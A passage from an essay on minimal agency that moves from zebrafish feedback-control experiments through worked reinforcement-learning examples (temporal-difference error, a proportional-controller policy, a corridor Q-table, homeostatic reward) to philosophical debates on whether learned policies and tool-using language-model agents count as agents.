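*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (2025) describes how researchers bring this loop under their control. They hold the larva in a gel that leaves its tail free and project moving stripes beneath it. A camera tracks the tail, and a computer shifts the stripes as if the fish had swum. If the stripes move forward at speed f, the fish makes swimming movements that would carry it at speed v, and g is the strength of the visual feedback, then the fish sees the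 ground move at

p = f − gv

The reference value is zero, since the ground then appears still. If f is 10 millimetres a second and g is 1, the fish has to swim at an average of 10 millimetres a second. If the experimenter halves g, the fish has to swim twice as fast. If g is zero, the loop is open and swimming doesn't change how fast the ground appears to move.

Yu Mu and colleagues showed in 2019 that larvae in an open loop swim harder at first but then give up for a while. A simple integral controller would make them keep swimming harder. Hindbrain cells that release noradrenaline respond when swimming has no visible effect. Their signals build up in glia, which are non-neuronal brain cells, and the glia eventually activate neurons that suppress swimming. Disabling the glia made the fish give up less, and artificially activating them made the fish passive. The 2025 study continues this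 line of research by examining the chemical signals that the glia use.

Giving up requires more than an error signal. The ground moves at the same speed whether a fish drifts idly or swims without effect, so the brain must also register that the fish tried to swim. The larvae respond when their actions stop producing results. Most of Hershberger's chicks failed to do so when their food moved away from them. But the larvae's response is innate and very general. They stop swimming altogether, much like the global freeze Tomasello describes in the first stage. Larvae also become immobile after electric shocks they cannot escape, and *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* links that change to unusually high activity in the ventral habenula, a different part of the brain.

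Daniil Markov and colleagues (2021) kept the feedback loop closed but made the feedback stronger or weaker, or delayed it by a fraction of a second. The larvae, which swim in short bursts, adjusted the bursts and the pauses between them almost immediately. A model of a simple feedback controller accounted for these adjustments. When a delay was kept in place for much longer, the fish gradually changed how they responded, as if they had learned what their movements now did. Fish without working Purkinje cells, the large neurons of the cerebellum, still made the immediate corrections but not the gradual change.

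Rosenblueth and colleagues guessed in 1943 that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement. But in the larvae, the feedback loop works without the cerebellum, which only adjusts the loop's settings. Lampreys have at most a rudimentary cerebellum, so this kind of adjustment may have evolved after the first vertebrates.

Work by En Yang and colleagues (2022) makes it harder to explain all of this with a stimulus-driven rule such as "when the ground moves, swim with it". They used virtual reality to carry larvae away from their earlier position, and the fish swam back toward it many seconds later. Cells in the hindbrain kept a record of the displacement, and the fish stopped making the correction when the researchers destroyed those cells. Like the fly that turns back to the direction of a wind that has stopped, the larva corrects an error it can no longer sense. The cells seem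 to store the error itself, which is how far the fish has drifted, rather than a separate picture of the goal.

Adult zebrafish may have something closer to an internal picture of their goal. Makio Torigoe and colleagues (2021) held fish still in a virtual tank and let their tail movements move the scenery. The fish learned to escape from an area where the wall colour signalled an electric shock. In about a third of them, the researchers found a group of neurons that became active only when the scene differed from the favourable one the fish had apparently learned to predict. These fish escaped more efficiently than the others.

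This signal looks like an error between what the fish perceive and an imagined situation, which is what Tomasello calls a goal. However, the signal is only correlated with efficient escape, and the other fish learned to escape without a detectable one. An observer watching only the behaviour might credit both groups with the same goal.

A hunting zebrafish larva would be the closest parallel to Tomasello's lizard. It turns toward a single-celled animal, approaches it in short bursts and strikes. *Neuromodulation and Behavioral Flexibility in Larval Zebrafish* reports that larvae raised with live prey catch more than larvae without that experience, and that destroying neurons in the habenula makes them less successful. Their hunting is therefore not wholly fixed at birth. However, it may improve without the fish learning anything about the value of food, and the review also reports conflicting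 results on how well such young fish learn associations in general.

### When a reward changes value

Published devaluation experiments on fish and reptiles are scarce, and researchers have hardly tried them with jawless fish. The fish and lizard studies described so far changed where the food was or what swimming did, but not how much the animal wanted the result, so they don't count as devaluation experiments.

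Experiments on reward contrast provide the closest evidence. When rats that have worked for a large reward suddenly get a small one, they typically do worse than rats that have had the small reward all along, as if disappointed. In 1967 Grant Lowes and M. E. Bitterman switched goldfish from a large reward to a small one, and the fish kept responding as quickly as before. One explanation is that a reward strengthens a goldfish's response without teaching the fish to expect that reward. Its behaviour would then resemble the habit of an extensively trained rat.

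That explanation goes further than the data. A fish might notice the smaller reward and still find it worth the effort, and contrast experiments do not isolate knowledge of an outcome as well as devaluation experiments do. If other fish and reptiles turned out to behave like the goldfish, that would not refute Tomasello's first stage, but it would leave no good evidence that early vertebrates met the stricter standard.

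### Cisek's history of behaviour as control

In *Resynthesizing Behavior Through Phylogenetic Refinement* (2019), the neuroscientist Paul Cisek argues that feedback control is as old as life, and so predates vertebrates. Cells first kept their internal chemistry within limits by adjusting reactions inside themselves. Once organisms could move, the feedback loop could extend through their surroundings. An organism short of nutrients could move somewhere that supplied them. Cisek regards behaviour as the part of the loop that runs outside the organism.

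Cisek starts with the simplest nervous systems he can reconstruct and adds changes in the order in which they probably evolved, whereas psychologists usually divide the mind into functions such as perception, memory and decision, and then look for each one in the brain. An early animal needed little more than a way to stay and feed where there was food and to move on where there was none. Vertebrates with good eyes also had maps in the midbrain that linked places in the field of view to movements toward or away from them, like the map that misdirected Sperry's frogs. Later structures refined these older loops and chose between them without replacing them.

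Cisek's account fits the evidence from fish well. The larva's immediate corrections are one feedback loop, which the cerebellum tunes. The account also resembles Powers's hierarchy, but adds a history of how the levels arose. Like any reconstruction from living animals, this history depends on which similarities were inherited from a common ancestor, and it becomes less certain the further back it goes.

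Cisek's account makes it hard to claim that feedback control began with the first vertebrates. They plausibly added the ability to see things at a distance, steer toward or away from them, and select among several such actions with the basal ganglia. Tomasello could accept this and base the first stage of agency on that combination of abilities instead of on feedback control.

Even this combination may not have begun with vertebrates. In *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity*, Fiore, Dolan and colleagues (2015) found that the basal ganglia and the insect central complex, which contains the fly's heading comparator, are similar in their organization and in how their neurons develop. If both were inherited from a common ancestor, animals were selecting among actions before vertebrates existed, but the two lines may also have evolved these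 circuits separately.

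## How a reinforcement-learning policy works as a control loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high score. Researchers call such a system an agent by convention, whether or not it meets any theory's conditions for agency. Anyone who can read the code of a simple reinforcement-learning program can look directly for reference values and comparators, which biologists have to infer from an animal's behaviour and neurons.

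At each step, the system observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings change, partly as a result, and the system receives a reward, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. The value of an action in a given state is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following the policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step's delay and 0.81 after two.

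An action can have a high value without earning any immediate reward. Butlin describes DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. In these games, a move that scores nothing may still be the only way to reach an area with many points.

### The acting loop and the learning loop

Such a system contains two feedback loops. In the acting loop, the state determines the action, the action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action. In the learning loop, rewards change the policy, so the system may act differently the next time it meets the same state.

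The acting loop is the one that resembles a lizard's pursuit of a cricket. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) treats the whole field as optimal control of systems whose dynamics the designer does not know. The policy observes the state before each action, so it can correct for random disturbances.

Either loop can run without the other. Engineers often train a system until it performs well and then freeze its policy. The frozen system still responds to each new state, but rewards no longer change how it responds. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize researchers for too often treating learning as a search for a solution, after which it can stop. Conversely, a program that chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts can learn without controlling anything. Rewards change which machine it tends to choose, but its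 choices never alter the state.

### What the temporal-difference error corrects

The learning loop has an error signal of its own, which is easy to confuse with the error in a control loop. Let Q(s, a) be the system's current estimate of the value of action a in state s. After taking the action, it receives a reward R and arrives in a new state s′, where a′ is the best action according to its present estimates. In Q-learning, a common method, the temporal-difference error is

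R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first two terms are a new estimate of the action's value, made one step later. The last term is the old estimate. Suppose the old estimate was 5, and the action led to a reward of 2 and a state whose best action has an estimated value of 4. With γ = 0.9, the error is 2 + 3.6 − 5, or 0.6, so the action turned out slightly better than predicted. Q-learning then moves the old estimate part of the way toward the new one. With a learning rate of 0.5, it rises from 5 to 5.3.

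Temporal-difference learning compares two predictions of reward and reduces the difference between them. This difference, the temporal-difference error, does not directly measure how far a perceived state is from a goal. If a starving rat learned this way, a fully expected meal would produce an error of zero, although the rat would still be far from well fed.

### A policy that is a proportional controller

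The control error, if there is one, has to be in the policy. For example, suppose a system is at position x on a line and an action u moves it by u, so its next position is x′ = x + u. The reward at each step is −(x² + u²), which penalizes both distance from zero and large moves. Future rewards count in full.

Suppose that the best total reward the system can get from position x is −Px², for some number P. The value of an action is then

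Q(x, u) = −(x² + u²) − P(x + u)²

This is highest when u = −Px/(1 + P). Putting that action back into the equation gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), so P² = P + 1 and P ≈ 1.618. The best policy is therefore

u ≈ −0.618x

*Neural optimal feedback control with local learning rules* (2021) gives the general formulas for this kind of problem, which produce the same answer. They also show how the policy depends on the time left. With one move left, the system should cover half the distance to zero. With two left, its first move should cover 60 per cent, and this figure approaches 61.8 per cent as the number of moves left grows.

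The policy is a proportional controller with a reference value of zero. From 10, the system moves to 3.82, then 1.46, then 0.56, for a total reward of about −162. Jumping straight to zero would earn −200, because the reward penalizes large moves. If a push adds 5 to the next position, the system lands at 5.21 instead of 0.21, and the same rule brings it to 1.99 and then 0.76.

In the same example, the two kinds of error differ. At x = 10, the system is 10 units from its reference value, but its temporal-difference error is zero once it has learned the correct values. It predicts a total of −161.8, which equals the −138.2 it receives for the first step plus the −23.6 it predicts for the remaining steps. An untrained system already at zero could have a large temporal-difference error because it wrongly predicts a penalty.

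The reference value here is zero because the reward is highest when the system rests there. Many rewards have no such peak. If a program earns a point for every coin it collects, for example, no number of coins would reduce its error to zero. According to the reward hypothesis, any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of rewards. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues report that this holds only if the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms, one of which requires a definite ranking of any two outcomes. Even where the hypothesis holds, the goal is something to maximize, and not necessarily a value to reach and keep.

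### Moving the rewarded point

If we freeze the policy and move the rewarded point from 0 to 4, the reward becomes −((x − 4)² + u²). Starting from 10, the system passes close to 4 on its first move and continues to 0, where it receives a reward of −16 at every step. The policy doesn't correct for the change because the reward is not one of its inputs. Powers's test for the controlled variable would find the same reference value before and after the change.

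If learning resumes, and the policy can include a constant, the system can eventually arrive at u = 2.47 − 0.618x, which brings it to 4. This rule has an implicit reference value, since the 4 appears nowhere in it. The alternative is a goal-conditioned policy, which receives the goal g as an input:

u = −0.618(x − g)

Here the reference value is explicit, and changing it requires no retraining.

| Step | Frozen policy | Goal-conditioned policy, g = 4 |
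|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.82 | 6.29 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.88 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 4.13 |

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, describe a more general arrangement in which the controller's parameters and a "goal descriptor" enter the control law separately. They rank systems by how much each system can change while running. At the lowest level, the parameters and the goal are both fixed, as in the frozen policy. At the highest level, the system revises its own goal. The goal-conditioned policy in the table can't revise its goal, g, which something outside it has to supply, just as a higher loop sets the reference value of a lower one in Powers's hierarchy.

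### A corridor with food at one end

Many simple systems store what they have learned in a table instead of a formula. For example, a system might move through a corridor of five cells with food in cell 5. It can step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the food earns a reward of 1 and ends the trial, and all other steps earn nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5.

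All the values start at zero, so the first successful trial changes only one of them. The step from cell 4 to cell 5 has a temporal-difference error of 1, which raises its value to 0.5. The next time the system steps from cell 3 to cell 4, it earns nothing but arrives where the best action is now worth 0.5. The error is 0.45, and the value of that step rises to 0.225. Credit for the food thus passes back, one step at a time, to the actions that led to it. After many trials in which the system also explores, the values settle as follows:

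| Cell | Value of stepping left | Value of stepping right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

A system that always takes the action with the higher value will walk right from any of these cells. If someone carries it back to cell 2, it walks right again, so the acting loop corrects disturbances. But no entry marks cell 5 as the goal, and the system never compares its position with anything.

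Suppose the experimenter now freezes the table and moves the food to cell 1. A system that starts in cell 2 walks right, away from the food beside it, until it reaches cell 5. It has no learned preference there because all its earlier trials ended in that cell. Whenever it steps back to cell 4, it turns right again, so it never finds the food.

With learning switched on, the system finds the food, but slowly. The first visit to the empty cell 5 produces an error of −1, and the value of stepping right from cell 4 drops to 0.5. The other values still reflect the food's old location. If the system starts in cell 3 and turns back as soon as it finds cell 5 empty, it wanders among the middle cells while the old values decline, and it reaches the food on its 22nd move, compared with two moves by the direct route.

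A goal-conditioned table would have a separate set of values for each food location. If its goal input changed from "cell 5" to "cell 1", the system would turn left at once, but only if it had already practised with food in cell 1. The formula u = −0.618(x − g) works for any g because it subtracts g from x. The table only looks up stored values, so a policy can receive an explicit goal without having a comparator.

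### When an outcome loses its value

Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it stores how good each action is but not what the action leads to. A model-based system learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to choose. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of expected next states and another of expected rewards. To choose an action, it works through every possible sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps and takes the first action of the one with the highest total expected reward.

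Suppose the food in cell 5 goes bad, so that reaching it now earns −1. When a model-free system returns to the corridor, it still has a value of 0.9 stored for stepping right from cell 3, so it goes to the food. A model-based system with the new reward in its table avoids the food from the first trial onward, without further practice in the corridor. In a devaluation test, the model-based system would behave like a rat after moderate training, and the model-free system would behave like a rat after extensive training.

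Having a model is not always enough to pass the kind of test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats. R-Max records the expected reward for each state, so if it found the bad food somewhere else, it would lower the value for that place and leave the value for cell 5 at 1. To pass, a system has to store which food is in cell 5 separately from how good that food is.

The two kinds of system also differ in how efficiently they learn. Recht found model-free methods considerably less effective than simple model-based ones on linear problems like the one with x and u, when the system does not know the dynamics in advance. But both can learn the rule u = −0.618x, and an observer who saw only the steering could not tell which method had produced it.

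### Rewards for approaching a set point

In all these examples, a programmer decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the needs of a body instead. They describe the body's internal state H by variables such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point, h*. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

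D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The numbers n and m determine the shape of the drive. If n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its deviation. An animal that is 10 units short of water gets a reward of 75 from a drink of 5 units, because the drive falls from 100 to 25. If it is 5 units short, the same drink gives a reward of 25, and at the set point the reward is −25, because the animal now has too much water. The formula also makes the animal cautious. At 10 units short, a guaranteed drink of 5 units gives a reward of 75, while an even chance of 10 units or nothing gives an average reward of 50.

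One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If an animal is 2 units short of water and drinks 1 unit, the reward is 3 when it has no other need, but only about 0.8 when it is also 3 units short of food. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger similarly suppresses sexual behaviour.

Unlike the temporal-difference error, this reward depends on the gap between a perceived state and a reference value, but it measures how the gap changes, not how large it is. A starving animal that stays equally hungry receives zero reward, as does an animal that remains at its set point.

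Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximizing this reward nevertheless keeps the body close to its set points, as long as γ is less than 1. For any path that ends at the set point,

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where D₀ is the drive at the start. Since D₀ is fixed, the path with the most reward is also the one with the least drive. Suppose an animal with a drive of 100 can return to its set point directly, or by a route on which the drive first rises to 400. With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns 100 and the detour earns 60. Without discounting, both earn 100, because the later recovery fully makes up for the earlier harm. An animal that weighed future rewards equally with present ones would therefore have no reason to avoid the dangerous route.

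The theory also explains corrections that begin before there is an error. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, rats received an injection of alcohol each day after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but after eight days the drop had disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. A simple feedback loop would not have responded to the cue, because there was no error yet to correct. A simulated system that learned from drive reduction began warming up at the cue, because this made the later deviation smaller. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can also learn voluntary actions of this kind, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold.

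Drive reduction doesn't explain everything animals find rewarding. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate what food or drink will do for the body, and calculates the reward from that estimate. This would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy.

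In a model-based version of the theory, the system learns what each action yields and recalculates the reward from the current state of the body, so it stops working for water as soon as it has drunk enough. A model-free version can also learn to stop, but it has to try drinking while sated before the value of that action falls. Recalculating the reward is enough when an outcome loses value through satiety. If a food has made the animal ill, even the model-based system would have to revise its estimate of what that food does to the body.

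### Later work on homeostatic reinforcement learning

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) review later work on the theory in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. Their review is sympathetic, since Gutkin helped create the theory. Researchers have applied the theory to neural networks that take camera images as input and to a physical robot. In one set of simulations, the reward depended only on the body's internal state, but the systems learned to move their whole bodies because they had to fetch food. Another group gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the next action, which worked better than a single learner in complex environments.

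The evidence from animals is more indirect. Nerve pathways carry information about the body's needs to the cells that release dopamine, and one study found that mice can learn to prefer fluids that rehydrate the body better. Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows that the brain calculates a reduction in drive.

Keramati and Gutkin assumed for simplicity that the system observes its internal state perfectly. In a later model, from *Homeostasis after injury*, the system has to infer that state from incomplete and noisy signals. Another later model, from *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), adds a second individual, whose internal state the first can sense.

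That paper's theory also includes the body's vulnerability, meaning that an animal in poor condition becomes less able to look after itself. The simplest simulations leave this out. In one, Keramati and Gutkin started 100,000 simulated systems 30 units from their set point and let them learn by trial and error. On average the systems moved to the set point, but at least one strayed as far as 61 units from it. An animal might have died at that distance, but the simulated system suffered no damage and could keep learning.

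## Whether simple reinforcement-learning policies are minimal agents

The rule u = −0.618x and the corridor table both correct for disturbances, as a thermostat does. If feedback control were enough for agency, both would be agents. Philosophers who have considered such programs usually require something more, but they disagree about what. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning itself provides what is missing. He wants the most basic distinction between agents and everything else, so he does not require plans, emotions or reflection on motives.

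### Choosing outputs for their later effects

Butlin's argument starts with AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet gave each category a probability for each photograph, and an algorithm then used the correct label to adjust the network's connections and make the right answer more likely. One pattern of activity might come to occur mainly when the photograph shows a panda. Training then preserves the link from that pattern to the answer "panda" because the pattern indicates a panda, so AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for agency.

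Yet AlexNet, like a heart, performs a function without pursuing anything. Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are not enough, and looks for the missing condition by comparing AlexNet's training with reinforcement learning. AlexNet's feedback contains the right answer for each photograph, and its answer has no effect on which photograph comes next. A reinforcement-learning system gets a reward that does not specify the right action, and its action helps determine what it observes next. To do well over many steps, it has to learn to exploit that influence.

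An output has instrumental value if it helps to bring about good results later. On what Butlin calls the instrumental view, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It has learned, at least in part, to match some of its outputs to particular inputs.
- The process that taught it is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs change later inputs influences it, and its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction.

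The corridor table meets both conditions. A step right from cell 2 earns no reward, but learning has given it a value of 0.81 because it leads toward the food. A system that has learned the rule u = −0.618x is an even clearer case. Its reward at each step is −(x² + u²), and its action cannot change the present x. If it maximized only immediate reward, it would always choose u = 0 and never move. It moves because a small penalty now prevents larger ones later.

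If an engineer derives the same rule and builds it into a controller, the controller is not an agent on this view, because it has learned nothing. The view also excludes a program that works out a good policy from a model its programmer supplied. It generally excludes programs that choose among slot machines too, since their choices never change the state they face.

The second condition is still fairly easy to meet. In Monte Carlo control, another learning method, a system follows one policy through many complete episodes and records how much reward came after each action in each state. It then favours the actions with the highest averages. It never stores where an action leads, but Butlin counts it as an agent because the recorded rewards reflect the effects of its actions.

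Natural selection resembles this method. *E. coli* cells tumble later when food is increasing, and this behaviour presumably spread because cells that had it left more descendants over their whole lifetimes. If selection counted as a suitable process, the bacterium would be an agent without learning anything. Butlin's first condition excludes the bacterium by requiring learning. But when he explains where goals come from, he draws a close analogy between learning and selection and allows that either might produce them. He writes that his account would gain support if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not. That result depends heavily on the learning requirement, which is the part he defends least.

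### Frozen policies, copies and imitations

Butlin describes two ways to think about a system that engineers have frozen after training. If an agent is anything that can learn to act for the sake of later effects, the system was an agent before training began and stopped being one when it was frozen. If an agent is anything whose outputs have the right kind of cause, the system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and remains one after it is frozen. Butlin prefers the second view, on which a frozen policy is still an agent because of how learning shaped it.

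Butlin, like Dretske, holds that two systems that behave identically can differ in agency. Suppose researchers record what a trained system does in every state, then use supervised learning, as with AlexNet, to train a new network to reproduce those actions. Butlin denies that the new network is an agent, because its training corrected it for failing to match the recorded actions and took no account of what the actions led to. He also accepts that if a perfect replica of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp, it would not immediately be an agent.

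Ordinary copying makes this position harder to hold. A company that trains a policy for a robot will usually copy the network's weights to many other robots, and copying a file, like training an imitation, is insensitive to later effects. If the copies are agents, Butlin has to explain why the imitation is not, since both owe their behaviour to the original's learning. He could reply that a copy contains the same mechanism that learning built, whereas an imitation has a new mechanism that produces the same outputs. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes agency depend on a system's internal workings as well as its history.

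Butlin considers ignoring history and asking how a system reasons at the moment of acting. He objects that this approach has trouble distinguishing AlexNet, which classifies images, from DQN, which plays Atari games, because both do little reasoning before they produce an output. Tomasello's feedback loop, however, distinguishes them without any history, because DQN's move changes the next screen, which affects its next move, while AlexNet's answer changes nothing it will later see. History still explains why DQN's loop leads toward high scores.

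### Reasons and degrees of agency

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that model-based systems that search ahead before they act have a form of agency that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. Butlin says that they act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals" (quoted in Dung, *Understanding Artificial Agency*). In the corridor, a planner in cell 4 steps right because its model contains the facts that this step leads to cell 5 and that cell 5 contains food, whereas the Q-table contains only a value of 1 for that step.

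Dung thinks that acting for reasons takes more than this. In his view, Butlin has described what psychologists of learning call goal-directed control. A person's brain also calculates the results of possible movements, but if the person can neither experience nor reflect on those calculations, it is doubtful that they are the person's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine and revise, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He considers this sufficient but leaves open whether it is necessary. A lizard probably does not reflect on its reasons either, so this dispute has little bearing on minimal agency.

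Dung gives no single threshold for agency. Instead, he rates systems on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** a system has some if attributing a goal to it helps to predict its behaviour, and more if it calculates the value of outcomes.
- **Autonomy:** it has some if it starts acting without a prompt, and more if it relies on learning instead of built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy:** it can affect the world without someone else's help.
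- **Planning:** it has at least learned to take account of instrumental value.
- **Intentionality:** it acts for reasons.

These ratings do not put the corridor table clearly above or below a bacterium. The table has a minimal capacity for planning, which Dung does not expect in bacteria, but it acts only in a simulated corridor and so has little efficacy. Dung welcomes such results, since he doubts that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency. But he also says that even minimal planning requires a non-trivial degree of intelligence, yet the corridor table, which consists of eight numbers, meets his definition of minimal planning.

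Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use a longer list of seven capacities. An agent can represent its surroundings, have goals, assign expected values to possible behaviours, decide among them, plan and monitor its actions, learn when its expectations fail, and do all this without outside control. They place two examples near the bottom of their scale. One is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room. The other is a sponge larva, which cannot plan but swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as people keep its limits in mind. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but only because the current carries it.

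A learning Q-table rates quite well on this list. Its temporal-difference error is the gap between expectation and outcome that Chai and Railton have in mind, whereas a fixed controller has no expectations. Such ratings are useful for comparing systems, but they do not establish whether any one capacity is indispensable.

### Whether a policy would change if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that gives a definite answer once a modeller has chosen the variables. Under this test, roughly, an agent is something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

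Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares, with cheese on the left or the right. Suppose the cheese is on the right 70 per cent of the time, and the mouse slips on 20 per cent of moves and goes the opposite way. The mouse then gets the cheese on 62 per cent of trials if it heads right and 38 per cent if it heads left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips on 80 per cent of moves, heading left becomes better by the same margin. A mouse passes the test if it would switch sides on learning of this change.

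An experimenter can also use the method to identify what the mouse is trying to get, by disconnecting a variable from everything it affects and checking whether the policy still responds to changes. The mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, so its position is only a means. Cheese is the goal because the mouse would still adapt even if getting it had no further effects.

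The test resembles the strict tests of animal learning. Changing the ice alters the contingency between action and outcome, and changing how good the cheese is amounts to devaluation. Kenton and colleagues turn these changes into a general procedure for finding agents in a causal model.

To apply this test to the corridor table, suppose the experimenter reverses the controls, so that "right" moves the system left and vice versa. If the table is frozen, a system that starts in cell 2 moves to cell 1 and then pushes against the wall forever. With learning switched on, the system also runs into the wall at first, but the values it learned earlier fall until it tries the other action. It reaches the food on its 20th move, whereas the shortest route takes three moves.

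Most of Hershberger's chicks failed to find a dependable solution to a similar reversal in a hundred trials. By this test, eight numbers that keep changing count as an agent in their corridor, but a chick walking to its food usually does not. The comparison is a little unfair to the chick, because its tendency to walk toward food works almost everywhere else and it can learn many other things. Even so, it suggests that the test detects the ability to revise a policy, and an animal can pursue a goal flexibly with a policy that it cannot revise.

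A network whose connections are frozen can sometimes pass as well. Jane Wang and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network with a memory, trained on many related tasks, could adapt to a new task through changes in its activity alone. A system without such a memory could pass only if its training counted as part of the system. The corridor table, for example, would contain different values if the controls had been reversed during training.

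However, counting the training as part of the system makes the test too broad. An engineer would have wired a thermostat differently if heaters cooled rooms, so the thermostat and its engineer together also pass. A reader commenting on the summary of *Discovering Agents* made the related objection that most people think of an agent as a physical system, and that it is strange to apply the word to a system combined with the process that created it.

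It can also be unclear how many agents a single program contains. In an actor-critic system, a part called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues count both parts as agents. The critic adapts when actions have new effects, because otherwise its predictions would be wrong, whereas the actor responds only to the critic. A modeller who doesn't count the actor as an agent may wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings. The same commenter would treat the whole system as one agent and the critic as part of how it decides. This fits better with Burge's view that agency belongs to the whole individual.

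### What simple policies lack

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny that language models such as ChatGPT are autonomous agents. A language model does not produce or maintain itself, and what it writes does not affect whether it continues to exist. Its training reduced an error that engineers chose, so it has no norms of its own. It does nothing until it receives a prompt, although programs that let it act repeatedly make it a more active source of what happens. These objections do not concern how well the model performs, so better performance would not answer them.

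Simple policies have most of the same shortcomings. A Q-table does not build itself, and it does not deteriorate when the simulated agent fails to reach food. The reward of 1 for food was also a programmer's choice. Giving the system a simulated body doesn't help, because the programmer also chooses the body's set points. But a game-playing policy keeps acting without a new prompt at each step, which is why Dung credits such programs with a minimal autonomy that ChatGPT lacks.

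Butlin offers a different source of norms. He argues that a system gets a standard of success from its history of learning, which preserves the features that lead to the right feedback. He has to say which histories count, because not everything that persists through its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin therefore relies on selection and on learning from feedback, which can build complex arrangements that reliably bring about a result.

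By Butlin's standard, the corridor table fails when it moves away from the food, no matter who chose the reward. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that failure does the table no harm. Although this is true, a reed warbler feeding a cuckoo chick also gains nothing from success, and it still seems to have a goal. Having nothing at stake is a better reason to deny that anything is good or bad *for* a policy than to deny that the policy pursues anything.

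Tomasello has no more reason to object to a programmer-supplied reward than to a thermostat's set temperature. His requirement that agents attend flexibly to relevant situations is harder for simple policies to meet. The rule u = −0.618x receives one number, and the corridor table receives only a cell number, so neither has anything to attend to selectively. DQN receives the whole screen and learns which parts matter. But it trains on each game separately and loses the ability to play the old game when it learns a new one, whereas a lizard can't survive long unless it still knows how to hunt after learning to escape.

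*How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, by Tomasello, describes a series of qualitatively distinct forms of agency leading to humans, in which language came late, as a way to coordinate shared agency. Engineers have built the tool-using agents of 2026 in nearly the opposite order. A language model first learns to predict human text, and engineers then connect it to a program called a runtime. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the runtime passes the user's request to the model, the model proposes an action such as a web search, and the runtime carries it out and returns the result. The cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met. This is a closed loop with an explicit goal, and it handles a far wider range of situations than a Q-table. Some of these agents also write out several plans and evaluate them before acting, which in Tomasello's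 scheme requires the executive tier that he attributes to mammals.

The internal organization is less like an animal's. *The Cartesian Cut* contrasts brains, in which prediction serves layers of feedback control, with agents whose rules for memory, retries and stopping lie largely in the runtime. Small changes in how the runtime formats its messages can therefore change what the agent does. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, warn against assuming that such agents can sustain coherent goals. These weaknesses support Tomasello's suggestion that engineers could benefit from studying how agency evolved, but they don't show that a tool-using agent has to repeat the evolutionary sequence. *The Cartesian Cut* denies that artificial agents must become more brain-like, and notes that separating the model from the runtime makes them easier to monitor. On a theory that defines agency by organization,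 the model and runtime together could still be an agent. On Butlin's theory, it matters whether the model has also learned from the results of its own actions, since training on text alone is not enough.

### Goals and plans inside trained networks

*Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether an AI system is an agent requires evidence about both its behaviour and architecture. Researchers have begun to provide the evidence about architecture for small trained networks.

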